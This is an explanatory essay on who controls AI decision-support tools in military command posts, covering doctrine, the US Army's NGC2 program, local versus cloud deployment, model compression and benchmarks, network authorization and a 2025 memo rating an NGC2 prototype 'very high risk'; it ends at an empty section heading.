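# Who controls AI tools in military command posts: authority, data, queries and outputs

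## Command posts and the AI tools used in them

A command post is a field headquarters, often mobile, where a commander and staff plan and direct military operations. It can occupy tents, shipping containers, a few vehicles or an ordinary building. Armies now use artificial intelligence (AI) tools in these headquarters to search reports, keep a shared map of the battle, draft plans and propose targets. Staff officers used to do this work under a commander who could watch, correct and replace them. When software does it, more people affect the result. A company trained the model, a distant headquarters may run the network, and somebody chose which reports the tool can read.

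### Command, control and the staff

Military doctrine distinguishes between the two parts of "command and control". The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) defines command as the authority a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment. Command belongs to an individual, not to a headquarters. Control is the regulation of forces so that they accomplish the mission as the commander intends, and it includes collecting, processing, storing and displaying information. An AI tool that sorts reports or updates a map is therefore used for control. It cannot command anyone under this definition because it has no rank or assignment.

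NATO's usage differs slightly. Its *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) treats control as the authority a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organizations, or of organizations not normally under their command. The alliance needs this category because member governments lend troops to a NATO commander under conditions and keep full command of them. *Mapping of C2* (2020), from NATO C2COE, the alliance's center of expertise on command and control, found that the only agreed definition of the term dated from 2017 and did not appear in doctrine. The 2025 doctrine uses nearly the same wording, defining command and control as the authority, responsibilities and activities of commanders in directing and coordinating forces and implementing orders.

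The U.S. Army and NATO agree that a commander may let a subordinate or staff officer decide certain matters in the commander's name but remains responsible for what follows. The Army holds commanders legally and ethically responsible for their own decisions and for the actions and failures of their subordinates. NATO says commanders "always retain responsibility", although the same paragraph advises them to delegate "responsibilities" to as low a level as possible. The sensible reading is that the subordinate becomes responsible to the commander for the task, while the commander remains responsible to superiors for the whole. The rule does not let either of them pass responsibility to a piece of equipment.

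In a brigade, for example, which is a formation of several thousand soldiers, the command post usually includes the commander, an executive officer who is second in command, a command sergeant major, staff sections for fields such as intelligence, operations and logistics, and liaison officers who link the headquarters to other units. The staff works around the clock. Each section maintains a "running estimate", a continuing assessment of whether the current operation is going to plan and whether the next one can be supported. The staff also makes recommendations and writes orders. Its authority comes from the commander, and trusted staff members settle routine matters on their own, so an AI tool's answer can shape a decision that the commander never sees.

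Commanders also have to protect the command post from attack. A large post makes it easier for staff to talk to each other, but also for an enemy to find them. The U.S. Army advises commanders to weigh dispersal, small size and mobility against the capacity they give up, and notes that some staff can do detailed analysis from their home station. These arrangements separate staff from one another and from their files, which is a large part of why software that can search and summarize from anywhere is appealing.

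### Where the tools enter the planning process

When time allows, a US Army staff plans using the military decision-making process. The staff receives a mission and analyzes it. It develops several courses of action, war-games each one against likely enemy moves, and compares them against a set of criteria. The commander then chooses one, and the staff writes the order. A commander in a hurry may skip most of this and decide from experience. The full process is slow, and a change in the situation can force the staff to start its evaluation again, so the Army has reason to want it faster.

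Early on, the staff mostly reads orders from above, intelligence summaries, terrain studies and reports from units. AI tools search and condense this material. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military systems, describes MetaConstellation, a platform from the American software company Palantir that combines feeds from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media. According to the survey, Palantir claims that users can question the platform in plain English and ask it to clarify its recommendations. Wood and colleagues add that journalists often seem to repeat Palantir's marketing without further scrutiny.

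Analysis also depends on the "common operating picture", a single display of friendly units, enemy positions and terrain that the staff builds from reports of differing age and reliability. Fusing those reports means judging, for example, that a drone video and a radio intercept concern the same tank company. A mistake here carries into every later step, because the staff will plan against tanks that do not exist or overlook real ones.

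Decision-support software for comparing courses of action dates from the 1970s, when it relied on intricate decision trees. Wood and colleagues describe a shift since then toward systems that learn patterns from data. These systems can generate, evaluate and rank options. Any ranking depends on how much weight each criterion gets, for example how an hour's delay compares with a higher risk of casualties. Officers debate these weights aloud when they compare options themselves, but in a tool the weights may be stored in a settings file, or they may result from the model's training without anyone having chosen them.

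Targeting runs alongside planning and continues through the fight. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025), an official Army article, reports that the 4th Infantry Division trained AI models to review sensor data and nominate targets during exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado. It gives no figure for how often the nominations were wrong. The commander reviews the information and decides whether to order a fire mission. After approval, someone must match the target to a weapon. A tool can help by comparing range, ammunition and time of flight across every gun in the division.

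All of these are decision-support tools, which inform or recommend a decision but do not carry out an attack. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human order, and states have separate rules for it. Wood and colleagues put the two in different categories and argue that criticism of one often does not apply to the other. The difference is more in how the software is used than in its code. A model that recognizes tanks in video can nominate a target to a commander, who can refuse it, or it can steer a munition through the last seconds of its flight, when the commander no longer has that chance.

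### Next Generation Command and Control

The best-documented attempt to put AI tools into command posts is the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control program (NGC2). GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog agency, describes it as four layers. The application layer holds the programs that staff use. The data layer gives those programs a shared store of data with common rules, and the Army expects analytic and AI services to help circulate tactical information there. The infrastructure layer provides storage and computing, with or without a cloud connection. The transport layer moves information between users by radio and satellite. A different Army program manager is responsible for each layer, so no single program manager runs everything that a tool's answer depends on.

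By August 2025 the Army had signed agreements for two software prototypes. Anduril Industries, a defense technology company, leads the prototype at the 4th Infantry Division, which is testing all four layers together. Lockheed Martin leads the other at the 25th Infantry Division, where soldiers run the new software on hardware from an earlier stopgap called C2 Fix. Army officials told GAO that they want all units to have access to the same data capabilities, even where their software differs.

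In the summer of 2026, the Army took reporters to a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reported more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, in one interface built around Anduril's Lattice software. That figure presumably describes the 4th Division's version, since Lockheed Martin leads the other. The applications cover radio communications, electromagnetic warfare (jamming, for instance), planning, drone operations and unit tracking. Soldiers carried tablets that showed friendly forces and buildings in real time. Some temporarily lost access to parts of the platform because of connectivity problems, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use the tablets. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, called the system "ready but not done".

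The Army is fielding Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) before the system is finished. DefenseScoop reports that III Armored Corps, a headquarters above the divisions, is already receiving baseline NGC2 equipment. The Army tentatively plans to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) faults it for having neither a detailed schedule nor a full cost estimate.

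### Answers with sources attached

Victor, a second Army project, pairs a discussion forum for soldiers with VictorBot, an AI assistant that draws on the Army's own records. A soldier might ask how to configure electromagnetic warfare equipment for a particular mission, an example that Semafor's *The US Army is developing its own chatbot* (2026) repeats from WIRED. VictorBot reads the forum posts, writes an answer and cites the threads it used, according to IBTimes UK's *US Army Builds First AI Chatbot for Troops*. The article also relays WIRED's interview with Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, who said that more than 500 repositories feed the system. The U.S. Army's *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (2026) says that a first group of users received the system that August and that a wider launch should follow in the fall.

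Those citations come from retrieval, in which the system looks up stored documents and gives them to the model along with the question, so that the answer is based on them. Press accounts blur retrieval with training. NDTV describes Victor as trained on data from real missions and, a few lines later, as linking to posts by other service members. Training alters the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model, and whoever holds that file can run the model. Once a report has been used in training, its influence on the weights is hard to find or remove. A retrieved document stays in its store, where its owner can correct, restrict or delete it. Victor may well use both methods, since Miller told WIRED that an unnamed vendor runs and fine-tunes the underlying models, and fine-tuning is a further round of training.

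Citations let a soldier open the cited thread and check whether it supports the answer, though a soldier with two minutes to spare may not open anything. They also don't show whether the search missed a better thread.

In a narrower example from outside the US forces, the American facial-recognition company Clearview AI has offered its service to Ukraine. The company claims to hold 10 billion images, including 2 billion from Russian social media. Wood and colleagues say it is unclear how reliable the system is overall and whether its image collection is legal. A Ukrainian officer using such a service would choose which photograph to submit, and the service would compare it only with images the company had chosen.

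### One question about a river

Suppose a brigade must cross a river before dawn, and its engineers have found three possible sites. The northern site has firm banks but lies within range of enemy artillery. Woods hide the central site, but its approach road is soft. The southern site is the safest but would add four hours of driving. A staff officer asks a planning tool which site the brigade should use.

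That question is a query, meaning any question or instruction a user gives to an AI tool. The application checks who the officer is and what that officer may see. It then adds standing instructions that the officer may never read, such as which sources to consult, what to rank first and what to refuse. The tool retrieves the engineers' survey, the latest enemy positions, the rainfall figures and the state of the brigade's bridging equipment. If the officer lacks permission for one intelligence report, the tool leaves it out, perhaps without notifying the officer.

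The whole bundle goes to the model, which may run on a server in the next vehicle or in a data center a thousand miles away. The model returns an output, in this case a ranking that puts the central site first and the southern second, with reasons and links to the survey. The system also writes a log, the stored record of who asked what, which data and model version the tool used, and what it returned. The officer reads the survey, notices that heavy rain fell after the engineers visited the road, and has to decide whether to recommend the central site anyway to the commander, who then chooses a site.

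Six things along that path are open to control, and different people can hold each of them.

| Object | In the river case | What control over it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The survey, enemy positions and rainfall | Correcting, withholding or deleting a report, including the outdated survey |
| Model | The weights and the version in use | Replacing or withdrawing the model, which could reorder the three sites overnight |
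| Settings | Standing instructions, permissions and ranking criteria | Making speed count for more than concealment |
| Queries | The officer's question | Deciding who may ask what; reading the question also shows where the brigade may cross |
| Outputs | The ranking and its reasons | Filtering or blocking an answer, or sending it to another headquarters |
| Logs | The record of the exchange | Checking afterwards how the recommendation arose, or erasing the means of doing so |

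Four parties claim some control over the AI tools in a command post. The local commander claims it because he or she must carry out the brigade's mission and will answer for the result. Higher headquarters claims it because many brigades share the same networks and data, so one unit's mistake can affect the others. The supplier bases its claim on its contract and, often, on its control of the model. Legislatures, courts and the states that negotiate treaties are outside the chain of command, but claim the right to set rules that bind the other three.

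## The case for control by the local commander

The case for local control starts from the rule that commanders remain responsible for the work they delegate. If the brigade in the river example loses vehicles on the soft approach road, its commander answers for the choice of site, regardless of how the tool ranked the sites. Someone who must answer for a result should be able to change what produces it, which here includes the outdated survey, the weight the tool gives to speed and the version of the model. If a distant office controls all of these, the commander is responsible for acting on recommendations he or she cannot improve.

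This principle is too broad if taken strictly, because commanders already answer for operations that depend on satellites, weather forecasts and artillery they do not control. That arrangement is tolerable because a commander knows roughly how a forecast goes wrong, can question the forecaster and can plan around a doubtful forecast. An AI tool's ranking is harder to judge, since there may be nobody in the command post who can explain the criteria behind it. The principle therefore supports a narrower requirement than ownership, which is that the commander can see what went into an answer, correct the unit's own data, change the criteria and stop using the tool. The argument for also keeping the model and its hardware in the command post rests on more practical grounds.

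### Local knowledge, broken links and radio emissions

A unit often notices faults that a program office would miss. An early version of the NGC2 tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. According to Axios, commanders pushed the vendors to redesign it so that soldiers log in once. Units also notice faults in data, such as a road survey that the brigade's engineers know was done before it rained. In FedTech's *Digital Transformation Teams Are a Core Part of the Marines' AI Strategy* (2026), Captain Christopher Clark, an AI lead at the US Marine Corps, says he wants Marines inside units who can write "disposable code" for one problem, use it and move on.

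Network links also fail in war. Both sides in Ukraine have jammed communications and often cut frontline units off from their headquarters, according to *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, an article from CSIS, a Washington research institute. A tool that depends on a distant data center stops working when the link is cut. Kaluderovic (2026), in *The coming compute war in Ukraine*, notes that by mid-2022 the country had moved more than ten petabytes (ten million gigabytes) of data to Western cloud services. This protected the records from missile strikes, but Kaluderovic argues that fighting is a different problem because troops need answers while Russia is attacking the connection. The article opens with an invented scenario in which a drone swarm loses its cloud link in mid-attack, which is not evidence that such a failure has happened.

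Transmissions also help an enemy find a headquarters. CSIS cites Ukrainian strikes on Russian command posts at Chornobaivka and notes that antennas, generators and vehicles make large posts stand out. Querying a machine in the same tent avoids the radio traffic that a cloud service would add, but orders and reports still go out by radio, and a large server may need another generator. CSIS recommends a hybrid, with central decision-making and enough local capability to keep units effective when communications are under attack.

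### How local deployment works

Local deployment means running the model and storing the data and logs on hardware inside the command post, with no need for an outside connection. Before the unit leaves its base, a technician copies the model weights and a program to run them onto a laptop or field server. An authorizing official, who accepts the security risk of a system and allows it onto a network, has to approve that version.

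The staff then loads the unit's orders, surveys, intelligence summaries and manuals. Software splits these into passages and builds a retrieval index, a kind of catalog that lets a search find related passages even when the wording differs. When the officer asks about the river, the software searches this index. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) shows one such system, built by the American company EdgeRunner AI. In it, the user selects a document, asks a question about it and can open the passages that the answer cites.

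Local storage does not by itself stop information from leaking. Access rules have to work on the same machine, and the search should apply them before any text reaches the model, because a model may repeat whatever it receives. The server also needs its own list of who may see what, which goes out of date whenever people change jobs while the link is down. The log is on the local disk too, and if the only copy is in the command post, it is lost if a shell hits the post. EdgeRunner's software can export the log so that a copy exists elsewhere.

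In TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*, Andreas Hellander, chief executive of Scaleout, which sells software for this kind of work, explains what happens when a machine loses its connection. It keeps using its last approved model and stores its detections until the connection returns. It then has to send up the brigade's new reports and download other units' reports, and higher headquarters may send a security patch or a new model.

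Two copies of the same report may differ. For example, the brigade may have marked the central road impassable while the division's copy still shows it open. Accepting the latest entry is a simple rule, but it could let a clerk's routine edit overwrite what an engineer saw. The argument for local control implies that the brigade's entry should prevail for ground the brigade occupies. When a model is updated, the server should check a digital signature to confirm that the new version comes from the approved source, and keep the old version in case the new one does worse. A commander may also want to refuse any change of model an hour before an attack.

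### Fitting a model into a laptop

Engineers measure a model's size in parameters, the learned numbers in its weights. A model with 20 billion parameters takes up about 40 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, and about 10 GB at 4 bits. The machine also needs memory for the question, the retrieved passages and the answer so far, and this amount grows with the length of the text. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a gaming laptop for its military test, with 16 GB of memory on the graphics processor. A 20-billion-parameter model would fit in that memory at 4 bits per parameter, with some room for documents, but not at 16 bits.

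Actual savings are a little smaller than this calculation predicts, partly because developers often keep some of the model at higher precision. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), a model with 30 billion parameters shrank from 61.8 GB to 20.5 GB, whereas simple division predicts a drop from 60 GB to 15 GB.

Compression, which engineers call quantization, rounds each number in a model more coarsely. In the Finnish test, it lowered the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 95.1 to 94.1 percent. *Compression Through a Context Lens* (2026), a test on Arabic legal questions, found changes of at most 3.2 percentage points when models answered without the source text. When the researchers supplied the relevant text, the compressed models scored between 97.4 and 99.2 percent. That supports using retrieval in a command post, although scores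 so close to perfect make any damage from compression hard to detect.

The number of bits alone is a poor guide to a model's accuracy. *Towards Green AI* (2026) reports that 8-bit versions mostly stayed within 2.5 percent of full accuracy and that 4-bit versions varied more. But in the Finnish test, Llama-3.1-70B scored 92.1 percent at 4 bits and only 65.1 percent at 8. The conversion method presumably caused the lower score. An army has to test the exact file it intends to field, because results for the original model may not apply to it.

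Compression harms reasoning more than lookup. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits loses less than 4 points on most reasoning tasks, and that small models lose more. Compressed models also tend to reason at greater length, which uses up some of the time that compression saves. Li and colleagues gave very small models tactical problems and got the worst results. Llama-3.2-3B, with about 3 billion parameters, complied with the laws of war in 31 percent of the relevant decisions at 16 bits and in 7.5 percent at 4 bits. Very small models are therefore bad at planning an attack even before compression, and compression makes them much worse. It probably has little effect on a model of 20 or 30 billion parameters that looks things up in supplied documents.

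### EdgeRunner 20B

The boldest public claim for a local military model comes from its developer, EdgeRunner AI. FitzGerald and colleagues at the company further trained gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI had released to the public, on 1.6 million question-and-answer records that other language models had generated from military documents. They compared the result with GPT-5, then one of the strongest cloud models, on four sets of military questions. Both models can reason for varying lengths of time before answering, so the team ran each set at three levels of effort.

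| Test set | Questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | Tie | Tie | EdgeRunner better |
| Combat medic | 446 | Tie | Tie | GPT-5 better |
| Cyber operations | 142 | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | GPT-5 better | EdgeRunner better | EdgeRunner better |

The company concludes from this that its model matches or exceeds GPT-5 on military tasks, apart from the two losses. That is a generous reading of the seven ties, because a tie means only that the test could not establish a difference, which can easily happen with 142 questions. On the combat medic questions at medium effort, EdgeRunner 20B made about 32 percent more errors than GPT-5, and the result still counts as a tie. At high effort it made roughly 70 percent more. A headquarters could tolerate a weak answer about infantry doctrine more easily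 than one about treating casualties.

The company published only relative error rates, so a reader cannot tell whether the two models got one question in twenty wrong or one in three. It keeps the questions secret for national security reasons, but offers an audit to members of the US military and civil servants. Three of the four question sets came partly from the same automated process that produced the training data. Army officers checked these three sets, and the company removed close overlaps. A former Army cyber expert wrote the fourth set, on cyber operations, from scratch, and EdgeRunner 20B showed no advantage on it. Another language model graded all the answers.

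The questions are mostly about doctrine, such as how artillery units provide counterfire when the enemy is jamming. A good score suggests the model could help a staff officer find a procedure, but it is weak evidence that the model could choose between three river crossings.

Speed depends heavily on the machine. The company measured the underlying model at 95 tokens (word fragments) a second on a high-end MacBook Pro and 23 on a MacBook Air. It assumes an average of 2,625 tokens per answer, including the reasoning, so an answer would take about 28 seconds on the Pro and nearly two minutes on the Air.

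### Newer models and outside tests

GPT-5 is no longer one of the leading models. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the companies Scale AI and Data Machines, tested twenty models in the autumn of 2026, including OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Each model was given ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and asked for a mission analysis, the step in which a staff states the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Muse Spark 1.3 did best, getting 62 percent of the experts' requirements right, and GPT-6 Astra made the fewest outright mistakes. EdgeRunner 20B was not tested, and a tie with GPT-5 in 2025 is little guide to how a local model would compare with Muse Spark 1.3 or GPT-6 Astra.

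The results of the same test are somewhat encouraging for armies that want to hold their own model weights. On a weighted scale where a perfect brief scores 1, Muse Spark scored 0.574 and GLM-5.3, the best model with public weights, scored 0.505. Each score has a margin of about 0.08 either way, so the gap may be partly noise. Models with public weights can still be very large. Qwen3.5-397B, one of the open models that Li and colleagues tested, has 397 billion parameters and would need about 200 GB even at 4 bits per parameter. A brigade could carry it on a server in a vehicle but not on a laptop.

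Larger models did much better in Li and colleagues' own tests, which posed 136 tactical problems drawn from conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6, a cloud model, complied with the laws of war in 92 percent of the relevant decisions and Qwen3.5-397B in 79 percent. Three models of roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters, running on the laptop, complied in 31 to 38.5 percent. These were general-purpose models far smaller than EdgeRunner 20B, so the result does not refute the company's claim. The grading is also open to question, because two of the three models used as judges, GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded their own answers and those of their direct rivals, and the third, DeepSeek-V3.2, was also one of the models tested.

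*ARMOR 2025* (2026), which tests models on military rules, found a smaller gap. The strongest models scored above 0.93 in most categories, and a weaker group scored between 0.69 and 0.84. The weaker group included a model with 80 billion parameters, so size cannot fully explain the gap.

The nearest parallel to EdgeRunner's work comes from South Korea. In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026), from two universities and the defense company Hanwha Systems, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on American military publications and defense news. It scored 86.0 percent on multiple-choice questions, compared with 78.1 percent for an untuned 30-billion-parameter model and 92.2 percent for GPT-5. On open questions it scored 64.5 to GPT-5's 72.3. These developers also tested their own product, and they used GPT-5 to filter the questions, which may have favored GPT-5. Military training evidently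 helps a small model, but no outside group appears to have published a test of whether it helped EdgeRunner 20B enough to match GPT-5.

### Working without a connection

Disconnected operation means working while links to other headquarters or the cloud are jammed, cut or switched off. There is little public evidence on how AI tools perform in these conditions. One example is the temporary loss of parts of NGC2 at Fort Irwin. Unfamiliar tablets led to the use of whiteboard maps there, so the maps are weaker evidence. Whiteboards still work during jamming, however, and no unit should give them up on present evidence.

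The Army's formal tests were still limited by early 2026. In an evaluation cited by GAO, the Army judged the radio and satellite links used in an NGC2 exercise that January and February "resilient and effective" but acknowledged that the exercise had not stressed them to full capacity. Later events were to test how the data layer and the cloud work together when an enemy denies or degrades the connection. GAO's audit, published in August 2026, gives no results from such tests, though they matter most for deciding where the model and data should sit.

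The Army is meanwhile paying for both approaches. Its fiscal 2026 request for NGC2 was about $3.3 billion, including $1.7 billion for links and $1.2 billion for infrastructure meant to work with or without the cloud.

The Marine Corps is considering networks that need no central server. Project Dynamis, its program to modernize command and control, will evaluate software from the company Ditto, according to ExecutiveBiz's *USMC to Evaluate Ditto Software for Project Dynamis Advanced Networking* (2026). Nearby devices pass data directly to one another over Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or military radios, so a brigade's laptops could share a new report after losing their connection to the cloud. *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (Tucker, 2026) reports the company's promise to network "whatever transports the customer brings", but the Corps has not adopted the product. Such a network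 can work without a data center, but the headquarters would still transmit, if over shorter distances.

### Weaker models, old data and scarce specialists

A commander who insists on local control may get a worse model. Defenders can reply that much staff work is lookup, which a mid-sized model does well when given the right document, and that the staff can use a stronger cloud model whenever the link is up. Cloud models also have failures of their own. In Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' test, a content filter cut off Claude Fable 5.1 mid-sentence on every attempt at one crisis and on four of five attempts at another.

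This reply is convincing for searching and summarizing but much weaker for planning. Across the main group of models in that test, the pass rate was 58 percent for points stated in a single document and 33 percent for judgments the model had to infer. About six in ten failures were omissions. A tired officer is more likely to catch a false sentence about the river than to notice that the tool never mentioned the enemy's bridge-hunting drones. Until someone shows that a local model can handle planning, a commander has good reason to use one for searching and summarizing documents and leave the comparison of plans to the staff.

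Old data is a harder problem for local control. A brigade that has been out of contact for six hours has current data on its own ground but aging data on everything else, including anything seen by satellite. Local control cannot supply the missing reports, though a cloud tool would supply nothing at all during those hours. Defenders of local control can also ask for the tool to show the age of each report beside the answer, so that staff do not mistake last night's enemy positions for this morning's. That display helps only if staff look at it, and they can easily overlook it when reading a fluent summary.

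Command posts also need people to look after their AI tools. In February 2026 the Marine Corps had six digital transformation teams, with two more on the way. Only one of the six was in a Marine Expeditionary Force, the Corps' largest kind of fighting formation. Clark said that many parts of the workforce were still missing. One remedy, a fellowship with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, takes Marines away from their normal work for five months.

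A brigade needs someone who can replace a bad survey in the index, change permissions, return to an earlier version and switch the tool off, but it does not need anyone who can train a model. An army could probably teach a signals sergeant to do this. Security is more demanding. The Army scans NGC2 software continuously for weaknesses, and during recent testing its monitoring tools isolated an oddly behaving application while investigators checked it. A brigade working alone could automate the isolation, but it would have to decide whether to turn the application back on with few people able to tell whether it was compromised or merely faulty.

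## The case for control by higher headquarters

The simplest argument for letting the service or a higher headquarters approve AI tools is that an army cannot post security specialists to every brigade but can gather them in one office that checks software for every unit.

A stronger argument is that a signals officer's shortcut in one brigade can endanger the others. If the brigade's server shares a network with fifty others, an intruder who gets into it threatens all of them. The officer may have had a good reason for the shortcut, such as a tool the staff needed before dawn, but would bear only a small part of the risk.

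Neighboring brigades also need consistent information. If one brigade's engineers record a bridge as "closed" and the next brigade's software recognizes only "impassable", a planning tool that uses both brigades' data may send trucks to that bridge. A higher headquarters has to choose the format and decide whose report counts. Central control matters even more for no-strike lists, which name hospitals and other sites that troops may not attack, because a brigade's own copy can be a week old. Wes Bryant, who used to direct air strikes for the US Air Force, told Military Times that military AI development had mostly gone into finding enemy targets. At the Pentagon's center for civilian protection, he had worked on ideas for using AI to update no-strike lists.

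The argument about shared danger is partly circular, since brigades endanger each other only because the army has connected them. A brigade with an isolated server can lose only its own data. Defenders of higher control reply that an isolated brigade cannot share a map or call on its neighbor's artillery. They are right about enemy positions and fire missions, but their case is weaker for a tool that searches manuals, which needs nothing from other brigades.

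### Who may accept a risk

In the US Army, authorizing officials decide whether a system may go on a network. The Army's *PPM CIO-065 Updated Amplifying Guidance for Army Authorizing Officials* (2025) reserves the post for generals, senior civilian executives and their equivalents, whom the Army's chief information officer appoints. Contractors cannot hold it. Only authorizing officials may accept a security risk on the organization's behalf, so a brigade commander who wants a tool cannot declare its risk acceptable.

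A new tool needs both an authorization to operate and an authority to connect. For the authorization to operate, an assessor examines the system and recommends a decision, and the authorizing official weighs the remaining risk against the need. For the authority to connect, a separate network official considers how the system could affect everyone else on the network and what the mission would lose if the system were not connected. The general who runs the Army's Network Enterprise Technology Command sets the conditions for connecting and makes the final decision when a system's owner departs from the assessor's advice. If a high risk remains that the owner cannot fix, Army Cyber Command assesses it. If the risk is still high after that, it goes to a council of three-star officers, which the chief information officer and the Army's head of operations chair jointly.

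In July 2025 the U.S. Army's *PPM CIO-085 Authorizing Officials for Operational and Tactical Enclaves* (2025) moved some of this power closer to the field by making corps commanders the authorizing officials for their own networks. A corps contains several divisions, which contain brigades. The corps commander may not delegate the decision or accept any risk beyond the firewall around the corps' network. (The memo's own example, however, describes the signals staff of XVIII Airborne Corps as the authorizing official.) A brigade still has to ask permission, but it asks a headquarters fighting the same campaign. This is a sensible compromise because the people who accept the risk would also suffer from it.

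The arrangement works less well when several services fight together. According to the memo, joint task forces in the Pacific have no authorizing officials of their own. A unit that joins either uses the task force's existing network or seeks permission to connect every piece of its equipment.

### The Army's block on NIPRGPT

Two authorizing officials can reach opposite decisions about the same tool. NIPRGPT was an experimental chatbot from the Air Force Research Laboratory, meant to give military personnel something like ChatGPT without the privacy problems of a consumer product. On April 17, 2025, the Army blocked it for everyone on Army networks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Defense Department policy encourages the services to accept each other's approvals but does not require them to. A former technical adviser to the Air Force called the block unusual, though not unheard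 of.

Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer of the Army's cloud agency, said the decision was his. In an Army survey, soldiers had described using NIPRGPT and similar chatbots in ways that made him worry about Army data. He also feared that Army and Air Force guidance on the same data would conflict, and he wanted the Army to be able to produce records of users' activity on request. Cost was another concern, because the Air Force might stop paying for a tool that soldiers relied on. He doubted that a written warning would have been enough, since soldiers use any useful tool they can reach online.

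NIPRGPT was a general chatbot for an unclassified network, so this was a mild case. In a joint headquarters, a similar disagreement could prevent an Air Force planner using an Army laptop from opening the tool that had drafted the morning's air plan. Each service acted within its powers, and neither outranks the other, so a defender of higher control can conclude that the decision belonged one level up, with the Defense Department. The block also left soldiers on Army networks without NIPRGPT for weeks before the Army introduced a replacement built on software from the company Ask Sage.

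### Access by role and by label

After a program is approved, someone must still decide what each user may see in it. One method is access by role, which is based on the user's job. A logistics sergeant may open fuel and bridging records, for example, while an intelligence officer may also open radio intercepts. When the sergeant changes jobs, an administrator changes the role, which updates the permissions. Another method is access by label. The document's owner marks it with a classification, such as secret, and with further limits, such as which countries may see it. A well-designed system applies both tests before it retrieves anything.

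A higher headquarters can keep a more accurate list of users than a brigade can. It learns sooner that an officer has left the service or lost a clearance, and it can close that officer's accounts everywhere. The Defense Department's chief information officer is moving access requests into a central system of this kind. The office says the system grants access in hours instead of weeks, withdraws it as soon as somebody leaves, and keeps a record that nobody can alter. However, a withdrawal cannot reach a brigade that has lost its link.

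Central monitoring can catch intrusions that no single unit would notice. A brigade may notice an unauthorized user on its own server, but it cannot see that one sergeant's account logged in from Colorado and Hawaii ten minutes apart. Defense-Aerospace's *Extending ICAM into field units as the Army readies automated account provisioning* describes tests of AI models that look for access at unusual times or places, or users who suddenly gain privileges. (ICAM stands for identity, credential and access management.) Army officials also want a "kill switch" to disable an account quickly.

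### The memo of September 5, 2025

An early version of NGC2 lacked most of these protections. Anduril had won a $100 million contract to build the prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft, and it boasted of having a working version in a battlefield test eight weeks later. On September 5, 2025, Chiulli, who was also the prototype's authorizing official, signed an internal memo that rated the prototype "very high risk". Breaking Defense first reported the memo. Reuters also saw it, and BNN Bloomberg carried the Reuters account as *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*.

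According to the memo, any authorized user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need. "We cannot control who sees what," Chiulli wrote. The system also kept no log of what users did, so a clerk could have read the division's most sensitive intelligence without leaving a record. An AI search tool makes this worse, because the clerk can find a sensitive report without knowing where it is.

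Applications from other companies were running without an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 unassessed vulnerabilities. Chiulli based his rating on the likelihood that an enemy could get into the system and stay undetected. Pomerleau, in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, quotes another passage, in which Chiulli complained of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

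Anduril called the report "an outdated snapshot" and said normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo was part of a process that had helped the Army sort and reduce the system's weaknesses. According to the Particle.news summary *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*, he also said that most of the problems took only days or weeks to resolve and that one application still needed work.

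Palantir's reply addresses very little of the memo. Chiulli's complaints were about access across the whole system and about other companies' applications, so they could be correct even if Palantir's own software was sound. Anduril's reply is more plausible, because early prototypes often have such faults and security reviews are meant to find them. But this prototype was already in serious use. On September 30, Anduril's website praised its performance in an exercise where soldiers fired 26 live howitzer missions.

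Defenders of higher control can point out that the warning came from an official outside both the division and the companies. But the Army's central offices had also bought the prototype and sent it to the division. Central control helped here because the official who judged the risk was willing to contradict the people who wanted the system quickly.

### What the Army changed

By the summer of 2026, Army officials were describing a stricter routine. Joe Welch, who oversees the modernization of command and control, told Axios that besides the continuous scanning, every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. The Army excluded vendors that could not meet its security requirements, and Army Cyber Command assessed the system's defenses alongside the field tests. The monitoring tools quarantined an application during testing, but Axios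 does not report what investigators concluded, so it may have been a false alarm.

These changes deal fairly well with the complaint about unassessed applications. There is less public evidence on access and logging. The quarantine shows that the Army now monitors applications, but not that it records each soldier's queries. In November 2026, Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel of the 4th Infantry Division described the shared data layer as "accessible from all Echelons" (Osborn, 2026, *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War*). He was praising its speed and may have taken the access rules for granted. An Army evaluation from early 2026, which GAO cites, still left a review of the system's vulnerabilities to later tests. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the Army itself, and a published retest of the memo's findings would be much more convincing.

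### The common data layer

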